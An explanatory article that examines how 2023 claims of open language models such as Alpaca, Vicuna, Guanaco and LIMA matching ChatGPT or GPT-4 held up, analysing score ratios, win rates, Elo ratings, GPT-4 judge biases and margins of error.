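# How well 2023 claims of open models matching proprietary assistants held up

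## How assistants were built and scored in early 2023

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. It is a proprietary assistant, meaning that people outside the company can use it through OpenAI's website or programming interface but cannot download the model behind it. An open model is one whose weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run, even if the licence restricts commercial use. In the spring of 2023, several small teams took an open model, trained it further for a few hundred dollars, and reported that it equalled or nearly equalled a named proprietary assistant.

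### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. First they train a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The base model learns a great deal of language and many facts this way, but it has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective misaligned because predicting a webpage is a different task from helping a user. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of requests and good answers.

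At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues went further and trained on human preferences as well. They began with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and hired about 40 contractors. The work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of a further set of prompts. From the rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.
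3. The fine-tuned model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They preferred it to a 175-billion-parameter model that had stopped after step 1 about 73% of the time. Training on demonstrations alone therefore improved the model, and preference training clearly improved it further. Size mattered surprisingly little in these tests, since the contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. They agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases, so even a careful preference test is quite noisy.

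OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. At launch, the company said ChatGPT was wordy because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. People who are asked in tests which chatbot answer they like better are likely to share this preference.

### LLaMA's weights and the Alpaca recipe

The first stage was by far the more expensive, and in February 2023 Meta made it possible for others to skip it. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial research licence. Researchers had to apply, and Meta decided case by case. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), described training fairly small models on unusually large amounts of public text, with a trillion tokens for the two smaller sizes and 1.4 trillion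 for the others. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though it was less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

The application process did not restrict access for long. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that someone had posted the weights to the forum 4chan and that anyone could download them by 8 March. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests. Hobbyists were already shrinking the smallest model to fit cheap hardware. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* noted that one user had run it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, at ten seconds per token.

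On 13 March, a Stanford group fine-tuned a LLaMA model on a small budget. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, *Self-Instruct* (2022). They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and prompted it to write more like them. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

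Alpaca's well-known $600 cost covered only the second stage, fine-tuning an existing base model. The fine-tuning run took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to train the base model, roughly 3,400 times as many. At Alpaca's maximum price of about $4 per GPU-hour, Meta's run would have cost around $340,000.

Even that second stage relied on OpenAI's work. The Stanford group trained Alpaca to copy the answers of the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, which had already gone through RLHF, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) noted. Unlike OpenAI, the group did not hire contractors to rank answers or train a reward model. An open model tuned on a proprietary assistant's outputs is called an imitation model, and later imitation models followed Alpaca's pattern.

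Alpaca's developers wrote that it behaved "qualitatively similarly" to text-davinci-003 on single requests, but they did not claim that it matched ChatGPT. Their evidence was a blind comparison on the *Self-Instruct* test set, which has 252 everyday requests such as writing emails or social media posts. The five student authors judged the responses. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

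This result is weak evidence. With 179 decided comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the count is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 58%. The test requests also came from the same project as the 175 seed examples. *Self-Instruct* reports an average similarity of 0.34 between the seeds and these requests on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, compared with 0.21 between the seeds and a collection of academic tasks. The higher similarity suggests that the test favoured the kind of request Alpaca was trained on, though the requests were far from copies of the seeds.

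Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity, and that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. They had therefore noticed a difference in accuracy that the score of 90 to 89 did not reflect. They also barred commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms against building competing models, and the lack of adequate safety measures.

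### Three ways to state parity

The Alpaca team counted wins. Later teams used other measures, and the same answers can look very different depending on the measure.

A score ratio is one model's total grade divided by another's, where a judge has graded each answer, usually from 1 to 10. The claim that Vicuna, an open chatbot from March 2023, had "90% ChatGPT quality" was based on a score ratio. A win-or-tie rate is the share of questions on which the judge preferred the model's answer to another model's or called the two equal. For either measure, the judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model (usually OpenAI's GPT-4) that grades or compares other models' answers.

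Suppose a judge grades an open model and a proprietary assistant on 20 questions, with these invented results:

| Number of questions | Assistant's grade on each | Open model's grade on each | Result for the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 7 | Win |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 11 | 10 | 8 | Loss |
| **Total: 20** | **175 points** | **161 points** | **4 wins, 5 ties, 11 losses** |

The open model scored 161 in total against the proprietary assistant's 175, a ratio of 92%. It won or tied on 9 of the 20 questions (45%), so the assistant gave the better answer on more than half. A reader who sees only the score ratio will probably conclude that the models are almost the same. Score ratios come out high because a fluent answer seldom gets a very low grade. An open model that scored 8 against 10 on every question would lose every comparison and still have a score ratio of 80%.

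The 45% figure also makes the open model look closer to the assistant than it is, because it counts every tie in the open model's favor. Counted the same way, the assistant's win-or-tie rate is 80%. With a quarter of the questions tied, two equally good models would each score 62.5%, so a reader who assumes that parity is 50% will underestimate the gap.

The third measure is a rating, borrowed from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) brought it to chatbots through a public site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Each model receives a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other:

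P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) work through the same case in *GenAI Arena*, using ratings of 1200 and 1100 for their own site, where users vote on image and video generators. A 200-point lead means A should win about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Adding the same amount to every rating changes none of these predictions, so a rating on its own gives no information about quality.

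LMSYS at first updated the ratings after each vote, raising a model's rating when it did better than the formula predicted and lowering it when it did worse, so the order of the votes affected the result. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so the open model in the table scored 6.5 out of 20, or 32.5%, which corresponds to a rating about 127 points below the assistant's. This result is the least favorable to the open model of the three headlines the table supports.

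There is a good argument for comparing models' answers instead of grading each one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons because a large crowd of users cannot easily share one grading standard. Later evidence suggests that even one person's standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes that rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with increases among both newcomers and voters who stayed on the site. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. An answer that a judge called good in 2023 might not be called good a year later, but the ranking of two models is a more reliable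 finding.

None of these measures determines who writes the questions or judges the answers, and the early tests differed widely on both. Alpaca's makers judged answers to an existing set of questions. Vicuna's team had GPT-4 write the questions and grade the answers. On the Arena, users wrote the questions and judged the answers.

### Benchmarks with right answers

Researchers also had tests in which each question has a correct answer that a program can check, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Four of these tests recur in the dispute over open models. The scores below, in percent correct, are from Touvron and colleagues' report on LLaMA before any instruction tuning.

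| Benchmark | What the model has to do | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 35.1 | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems set in words | 11.0 | 17.8 | 50.9 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python programs that pass a set of tests | 10.5 | 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions without looking anything up | 22.0 | 28.1 | 35.0 |

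For MMLU and Natural Questions the models saw five solved examples before each question.

MMLU offers four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model that Alpaca was built on scored only ten points above that. Touvron and colleagues cite 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. They also tried a brief round of instruction tuning on their largest model, which raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. That gain was small compared with the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's. Taori and colleagues reported no scores on any of the four benchmarks when they announced Alpaca, and listed more rigorous evaluation as future work.

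## Vicuna and Guanaco: claims resting on GPT-4's grades (March to May 2023)

Seventeen days after Alpaca's release, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed that its open chatbot had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot. The Alpaca team had avoided making such a claim. LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and several other universities, used GPT-4 both to write the test questions and to grade the answers. In May, researchers at the University of Washington tested a model called Guanaco on the same questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge, and reported that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance.

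### Vicuna's training and its 80 questions

Vicuna is an imitation model that LMSYS made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Whole conversations are longer than the single requests Alpaca was trained on, so the team raised the length of text the model could handle from 512 tokens to 2,048. They trained it to produce only the chatbot's side of each conversation.

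Training Vicuna took one day on eight GPUs. It cost about $300 instead of about $1,000 because the team rented cheap machines that the provider could take back at any time. As with Alpaca, the price excludes Meta's training of the base model. It also includes nothing for data, since ChatGPT wrote the answers and its users posted them for free.

LMSYS chose not to use the *Self-Instruct* test set that the Alpaca team had used, arguing that the best chatbots answered its requests so well that people could hardly tell the answers apart. The team instead defined eight categories, including roleplay, Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities without looking them up), and coding and mathematics. GPT-4 wrote questions for each category, and the team kept ten from each to form the 80-question Vicuna benchmark. One question asks the chatbot to imagine that it is a time traveller from the year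 3000 and describe the technology it has seen. Questions like this have no correct answer, so the score depends entirely on the judge.

The team gave GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to a question in a single prompt and asked it to grade each answer out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. They then added up each chatbot's grades over the 80 questions, for a maximum of 800.

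### What the 92% measured

LMSYS published the totals for four pairings. The last column below is simple division.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, without fine-tuning | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline figure of 92% is Vicuna's total score of 638 divided by ChatGPT's 693. Vicuna averaged 8.0 per question and ChatGPT 8.7. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions (36 of 80), so ChatGPT got the higher grade on the other 44.

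The announcement's opening summary used the figure of 90% for two different measures. It claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard, which is a ratio of scores, and that it outperformed LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases, which is a share of questions. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to Alpaca's on more than 90% of questions, yet Alpaca's total score was still 83% of Vicuna's. Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total score is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and Vicuna matched or beat ChatGPT on 45% of questions.

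Vicuna's own total also casts doubt on the grades. According to LMSYS, the team collected one set of answers from each chatbot, so GPT-4 graded the same Vicuna answers in every pairing. Yet their total ranged from 638 when paired with ChatGPT's answers to 704 when paired with Alpaca's. That 66-point spread is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT, and 704 is higher than ChatGPT's own 693. GPT-4 evidently graded each answer partly by comparison with the one next to it, and gave Vicuna higher grades when the other answer was poor. A score ratio wrongly treats these grades as fixed amounts of quality.

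GPT-4 also gave high grades to a weak model. LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning is a base model that barely follows instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a later paper from the Vicuna team, notes that people often do not prefer the model's answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 still gave it 513 points, or 6.4 per question, which left only the few points above that to distinguish working chatbots from one another.

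Measuring from LLaMA's total instead of from zero allows for this. ChatGPT scored 180 points above LLaMA and Vicuna scored 125 points above it, so Vicuna covered about 70% of the distance. This figure is rough because GPT-4 graded LLaMA beside Vicuna and might have scored it lower beside ChatGPT, which would raise Vicuna's share somewhat. Even so, 70% probably describes what fine-tuning achieved better than 92% does.

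LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90% in the title and, in the accompanying note, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work. It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna struggled with basic mathematics and had limited coding ability. Vicuna's score was probably higher as a result, because errors that GPT-4 missed would help whichever model made more of them.

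Others repeated the number without the note. One was MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI and was a partner in the project. Its *Collaboration releases Vicuna* credited the model with 90% of ChatGPT's subjective quality and argued that this undermined the belief that larger models give better results. A ratio of grades on 80 questions is far too little evidence for that conclusion. The AI news site The Decoder ran a more accurate headline on its article *Vicuna*, saying that GPT-4 liked the chatbot almost as much as it liked ChatGPT.

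The Vicuna team soon moved away from the test. In May, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) observed that open models like Vicuna could perform on par with GPT-4 on easy questions. LMSYS later added a notice to the Vicuna benchmark's code advising against its use, because the questions are relatively easy and the method does not address position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. LMSYS had rejected the *Self-Instruct* requests because they were also too easy to distinguish good chatbots from one another. By June, however, other teams had taken up the approach, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) noted.

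### How QLoRA made Guanaco cheap to train

The University of Washington group was among those teams. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, were mainly presenting a cheaper method of fine-tuning, and they built Guanaco to demonstrate it. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. QLoRA brought this below 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU. The method has three parts:

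1. It compresses each weight from 16 bits to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values. Most weights in a trained network lie close to zero, so the team packed the 16 values more densely there.
2. It freezes the compressed weights, so training never changes them.
3. It adds a small adapter beside each of the model's large weight matrices and trains only the adapters.

For one matrix, the calculation is

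Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

Here X is the input, W is the frozen matrix, L₁ and L₂ are the two thin matrices that make up the adapter, and s is a fixed scaling factor. An 8,000-by-8,000 matrix holds 64 million weights. An adapter of width 64, which the team used for Guanaco, would add an 8,000-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-8,000 matrix, or about one million trainable weights. Whenever the program uses W, it temporarily unpacks the 4-bit values to 16 bits.

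The evidence for the QLoRA method itself is good and doesn't depend on GPT-4's grades. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LaMA at four sizes on two datasets and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The 4-bit models averaged 53.1%, and models with ordinary 16-bit adapters averaged 53.0%. The team acknowledged as a limitation that they lacked the resources to check whether QLoRA also matches full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

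### Training data from volunteers

The group trained Guanaco on data from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open assistant from human-written conversations. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote requests, replied as the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 8,576 of them synthetic. The project's guidelines prohibited pasting in text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people who did so and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but admitted that these measures could not catch everything.

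Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,846 examples by the published version's count. They trained Guanaco on these with supervised learning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People had written nearly all the replies, so Guanaco was not an imitation model, apart from any ChatGPT text that had slipped through. If its score was too high, deliberate copying of ChatGPT could not explain it.

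OpenAssistant's organisers had also claimed parity in April. They fine-tuned Pythia-12B, an open base model with 12 billion parameters, and asked people to choose between its answers and those of GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected 7,042 comparisons from 348 submissions, and Pythia won 48.3% of those that weren't ties. They also described Pythia's answers as 93.5% as preferable as GPT-3.5-turbo's, which is 48.3 divided by 51.7. Their margin of error, 1.28 percentage points, is too small because they treated all the comparisons as independent, although each submission supplied about 20.

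People, not GPT-4, judged this comparison, but the result may still overstate the open model's quality. The German technology site heise online suggested one reason in *OpenAssistant*: the assistant censored its answers less than ChatGPT did, and users probably liked that. *QLoRA*, by Dettmers and colleagues, gives another reason for doubt. It tested OpenAssistant's own 33-billion-parameter model, built on LLaMA and trained with RLHF. The May 2023 version of the paper put this model's score at 94.9% of ChatGPT's, but that was apparently a copying error, since the figures matched Vicuna's in every score column and the published version gives 78.1%. It would be surprising if a smaller model from the same project nearly equalled ChatGPT when the larger one was so far behind.

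### Taking the 99.3% apart

Dettmers and colleagues followed LMSYS's method but improved it in one respect. They had GPT-4 grade every pair of answers twice, once with ChatGPT's answer first and once with the other model's answer first, and reported the mean. Some of their results, as a percentage of ChatGPT's total:

| Model | ChatGPT's answer first | Model's answer first | Mean | 95% confidence interval |
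|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 119.4 | 110.1 | 114.5 | ±2.6 |
| Guanaco 65B | 96.7 | 101.9 | 99.3 | ±4.4 |
| Guanaco 33B | 96.5 | 99.2 | 97.8 | ±4.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.2 | 98.7 | 94.9 | ±4.5 |
| Bard | 93.2 | 96.4 | 94.8 | ±4.1 |
| Guanaco 7B | 84.1 | 89.8 | 87.0 | ±5.4 |
| Alpaca 65B | 63.0 | 77.9 | 70.7 | ±4.3 |
| FLAN v2 65B | 37.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | ±4.6 |

Guanaco's 99.3% is the average of a narrow loss (96.7%) when ChatGPT's answer came first and a narrow win (101.9%) when its own did. GPT-4 gave higher grades to whichever answer came first. This bias was larger for most of the weaker models and reached 23 points for the last one in the table. GPT-4's own answers were an exception, scoring higher when they came second.

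Vicuna's row provides a check on LMSYS's original figure of 92%. Vicuna scored 91.2% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 98.7% when its own came first. The same 80 questions and the same judge could therefore have produced a headline of 91% or 99%, depending on the order of the answers.

Averaging the two orders deals with that problem but still leaves a margin of error of 4.4 points around Guanaco's 99.3%, a range of 94.9% to 103.7%. Even if the scale is reliable, Guanaco could be slightly better than ChatGPT or about 5% worse. Its interval also overlaps with those of Vicuna and Bard. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty came from the scale, since nobody had defined what an 8 out of 10 should mean from one question to the next. They recommended direct comparisons instead.

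One limit of the Vicuna benchmark was that a model could score far higher than another that did much better on MMLU, a test of exam subjects. Guanaco 7B got 87% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark but only 36.6% on MMLU, barely above the 35.1% of the LLaMA model it was built on. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on FLAN v2, a collection of 1,836 mostly academic tasks, scored 63.9% on MMLU but only 48.4% on the Vicuna benchmark.

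Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a model does well on a benchmark when its training data resemble the benchmark. OpenAssistant conversations resemble the Vicuna questions, and FLAN v2 tasks resemble the MMLU exam. Length may also have affected the results, because the team's training settings allowed 512 tokens for OpenAssistant conversations and only 128 for FLAN v2 answers. Fine-tuning did not improve the largest Guanaco's MMLU score, which was 62.2%, slightly below its base model's 63.4%.

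### Human raters and a larger set of questions

Dettmers and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare pairs of answers to the Vicuna questions. Three workers judged each pair. GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. The team turned the results into chess-style ratings, then repeated the GPT-4 comparisons and ratings with 953 user messages from OpenAssistant data they had set aside for validation.

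| Model | Human raters, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 953 OpenAssistant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 | not tested |

The human ratings appear to support Guanaco even more strongly than GPT-4's grades do, but they are weak evidence for the 65B model if they are wrong about the 7B one. Guanaco 65B led ChatGPT by 107 points, so raters would prefer it about 65% of the time. The same raters put Guanaco 7B third, ahead of the 13B and 33B versions trained on the same data, while GPT-4 ranked it last of eight. By the human ratings, Guanaco 7B should beat ChatGPT about 63% of the time, yet its developers wrote in the May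 version of the paper that fine-tuned 7B models do not reach ChatGPT's quality.

With Guanaco 7B removed, human raters and GPT-4 rank the other seven models in the same order, except that ChatGPT and Guanaco 13B swap places. They agreed much less on individual questions. The team measured this agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between GPT-4 and the majority of the human raters was 0.25. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, this would mean they agreed on about half of the comparisons, compared with a third by chance.

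The human raters did not agree very well with one another either (kappa = 0.42), and they agreed even less when both models were strong. Dettmers and colleagues compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B themselves, the same two models behind the 99.3% figure, and disagreed with one another about many of them. Two chatbots may look equal because they are equally good, or because the questions are too easy and the criteria too vague for anyone to say which is better.

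GPT-4 ranked Vicuna and ChatGPT differently depending on how it was asked to compare them. When it graded answers out of ten, Vicuna's score was 94.9% of ChatGPT's. When it simply chose the better answer, Vicuna came out ahead, with wins exceeding losses by 10% of the judgments. Both results used the same 80 questions and both answer orders. Vicuna may have won narrowly on many questions and lost heavily on a few, or GPT-4 may judge differently when it has to give a grade.

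The open models did worse against ChatGPT on the larger set of prompts. On the Vicuna questions, GPT-4 as judge put Guanaco 65B 56 points ahead of ChatGPT, but on the 953 OpenAssistant prompts ChatGPT led by 1015 to 1008. A seven-point gap predicts that ChatGPT would win about 51% of the time, so this test supports rough equality between the two, at least in GPT-4's judgment, but not the idea that Guanaco was better. The test should have favored Guanaco, which had trained on other conversations from the same volunteers. Vicuna fell further, from eight points ahead of ChatGPT to 79 behind. Dettmers and colleagues pointed out that the prompts were in several languages and that Vicuna had trained only on English, which may explain part of its fall.

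Based on human ratings, the paper gives Guanaco 65B and 33B a 30% chance of beating GPT-4, which it calls the highest figure reported to that date. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ratings for the 65B model imply 13% on the Vicuna questions and 16% on the OpenAssistant prompts. Part of the difference may be GPT-4's preference for its own answers, which the team noticed.

The ratings in the paper's opening table have a margin of error of one point, which can make them look more precise than they are. The margin reflects only how much the ratings varied when the team recalculated them over 10,000 random orderings of the matches. It leaves out the uncertainty from having only 80 questions. If one model won 65% of a direct comparison on 80 questions, the margin on that figure would be about ten percentage points.

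Dettmers and colleagues also looked for failures that the scores would not reveal. Asked when the singer who popularised an old song was born, Guanaco confidently named the wrong singer. Asked to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then gave factors that did not multiply to 1833. The paper gives the correct answer as 3 × 17 × 43, but that equals 2193. The prime factors of 1833 are 3, 13 and 47. Even when a question has a correct answer, checking a response takes work that people and language models can easily skip.

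The abstract that reported the 99.3% figure also warned that current chatbot benchmarks were "not trustworthy" for measuring chatbot performance. The researchers had checked for overlap between the training data and the Vicuna questions and found none. They based the warning on disagreements between judges and between benchmarks. Arena users soon judged Guanaco less favourably, and in the June leaderboard data hosted by Hugging Face (2023), Guanaco 33B rated below GPT-3.5-turbo.

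*Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey of fine-tuning methods, still repeats the 99.3% figure without its margin of error and presents it as evidence of QLoRA's efficiency. The survey also describes QLoRA as a standard technique among LLaMA users. The comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit models on MMLU is much better evidence of QLoRA's success, because it tested the method directly and used questions with right answers.

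## LIMA, WizardLM and the leaked Google memo (April and May 2023)

Guanaco's training set held fewer than 10,000 conversations. In *LIMA*, published the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model of the same size on 1,000 examples and compared it with GPT-4, a stronger model than the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in the Vicuna and Guanaco claims. According to the abstract, human judges rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

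### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, suspected that a base model learns nearly everything it knows before fine-tuning, which then mainly teaches it how to present an answer. If they were right, a small number of good examples would be enough. They started with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and gathered these pairs of requests and answers:

- 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites
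- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum
- 50 from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks
- 200 that they wrote themselves

LIMA's researchers took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and removed any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. They also wrote answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. LIMA was not an imitation model, because its training answers were written by people rather than ChatGPT.

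### What 43% against GPT-4 means

The team had LIMA and five other models answer each of 300 test prompts once. The five included Anthropic's Claude and a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca that the team had trained itself. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to a prompt with one opponent's and judged whether either was significantly better, and if so, which. The team then gave GPT-4 the same instructions and the same pairs.

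| Opponent | LIMA better | Tie | Opponent better | LIMA's win-or-tie rate | The same rate with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 34% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 53% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 77% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 83% |

GPT-4 won 57% of the comparisons, about three times as many as LIMA, which won 18%. The other 25% were ties, and the abstract's figure of 43% counts them all for LIMA. Counting them for GPT-4 instead gives it 82%. If each tie counts as half a win, LIMA scores 30.5%, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 143 points below GPT-4's.

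Some of the ties may also hide mild preferences, because the form shown in Zhou and colleagues' appendix had no option for a slightly better answer. A worker who mildly preferred GPT-4's answer would probably have chosen "neither", and that vote would have counted for LIMA in the abstract. Workers who mildly preferred LIMA's answer would probably have chosen "neither" too, so it is unclear how far this shifted the result.

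LIMA's 58% against Bard includes ties. Bard won more often, by 42% to 33%. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on that nine-point lead is about ten points, as it is for LIMA's nine-point lead over text-davinci-003, the model that Alpaca had imitated. The human study therefore shows that LIMA was behind GPT-4 and Claude and ahead of Alpaca, but it doesn't settle how LIMA compared with Bard or text-davinci-003. GPT-4's judgments ranked the opponents in the same order but with larger gaps, and LIMA beat text-davinci-003 by 54% to 23%.

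Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the judges agreed with one another. On 50 comparisons, they gave a pair of judges one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them had called a tie. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, and crowd workers paired with GPT-4 scored 78%. Those figures look high partly because the scoring is lenient. Two judges choosing among the three options at random would score about 56%.

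The choice of test prompts is a bigger concern. The researchers split into two groups. Group A wrote 200 of the training prompts, and Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts; the other 70 came from Reddit. According to a footnote, there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which left "certain shared priors" in the data. Of 50 test prompts the team examined, 43 had a training example related in format, such as a request for advice or a letter.

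To test whether related training examples mattered, LIMA's developers graded its answers to 20 prompts that had none. They found that 20% failed, compared with 12% of the original 50, and concluded that LIMA generalises well. But the developers were grading their own model, and a comparison of four failures in 20 with six in 50 could easily miss a real difference.

LIMA was also much weaker in conversation, which the 300 prompts did not test. In six of ten live chats, it stopped following the request within three exchanges. After the team added 30 example dialogues to the training data, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The 43% figure came from the model trained without those dialogues.

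Much of this is in the LIMA paper, but not in its abstract. The introduction says people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The closing discussion says LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### WizardLM's harder instructions

WizardLM, which a team from Microsoft and Peking University introduced in April, was an imitation model. Its developers thought that the requests in datasets like Alpaca's were too simple, and that people would struggle to write enough difficult ones. *WizardLM* (2023) describes their solution, Evol-Instruct, in which a language model makes the requests harder:

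1. The team starts with a set of existing instructions, in this case Alpaca's.
2. ChatGPT rewrites an instruction to make it more difficult, for instance by adding a constraint, making it more specific or requiring more steps of reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the sum 1+1 becomes a cubic equation. Alternatively, ChatGPT writes a new instruction on a rarer topic, to add variety.
3. A filter removes failed rewrites, such as those that add nothing or that ChatGPT cannot answer.
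4. The team repeats the process for several rounds, has ChatGPT answer the instructions, and fine-tunes LLaMA on the results.

The team's best-known claim was that WizardLM had more than 90% of ChatGPT's "capacity" on 17 of 29 skills. Capacity here means WizardLM's score on a skill, such as mathematics or writing, as a percentage of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 graded the answers to 218 questions that the team had collected, an average of seven or eight per skill. With so few questions, a single answer that gets a 2 instead of a 9 lowers the percentage for that skill by about ten points.

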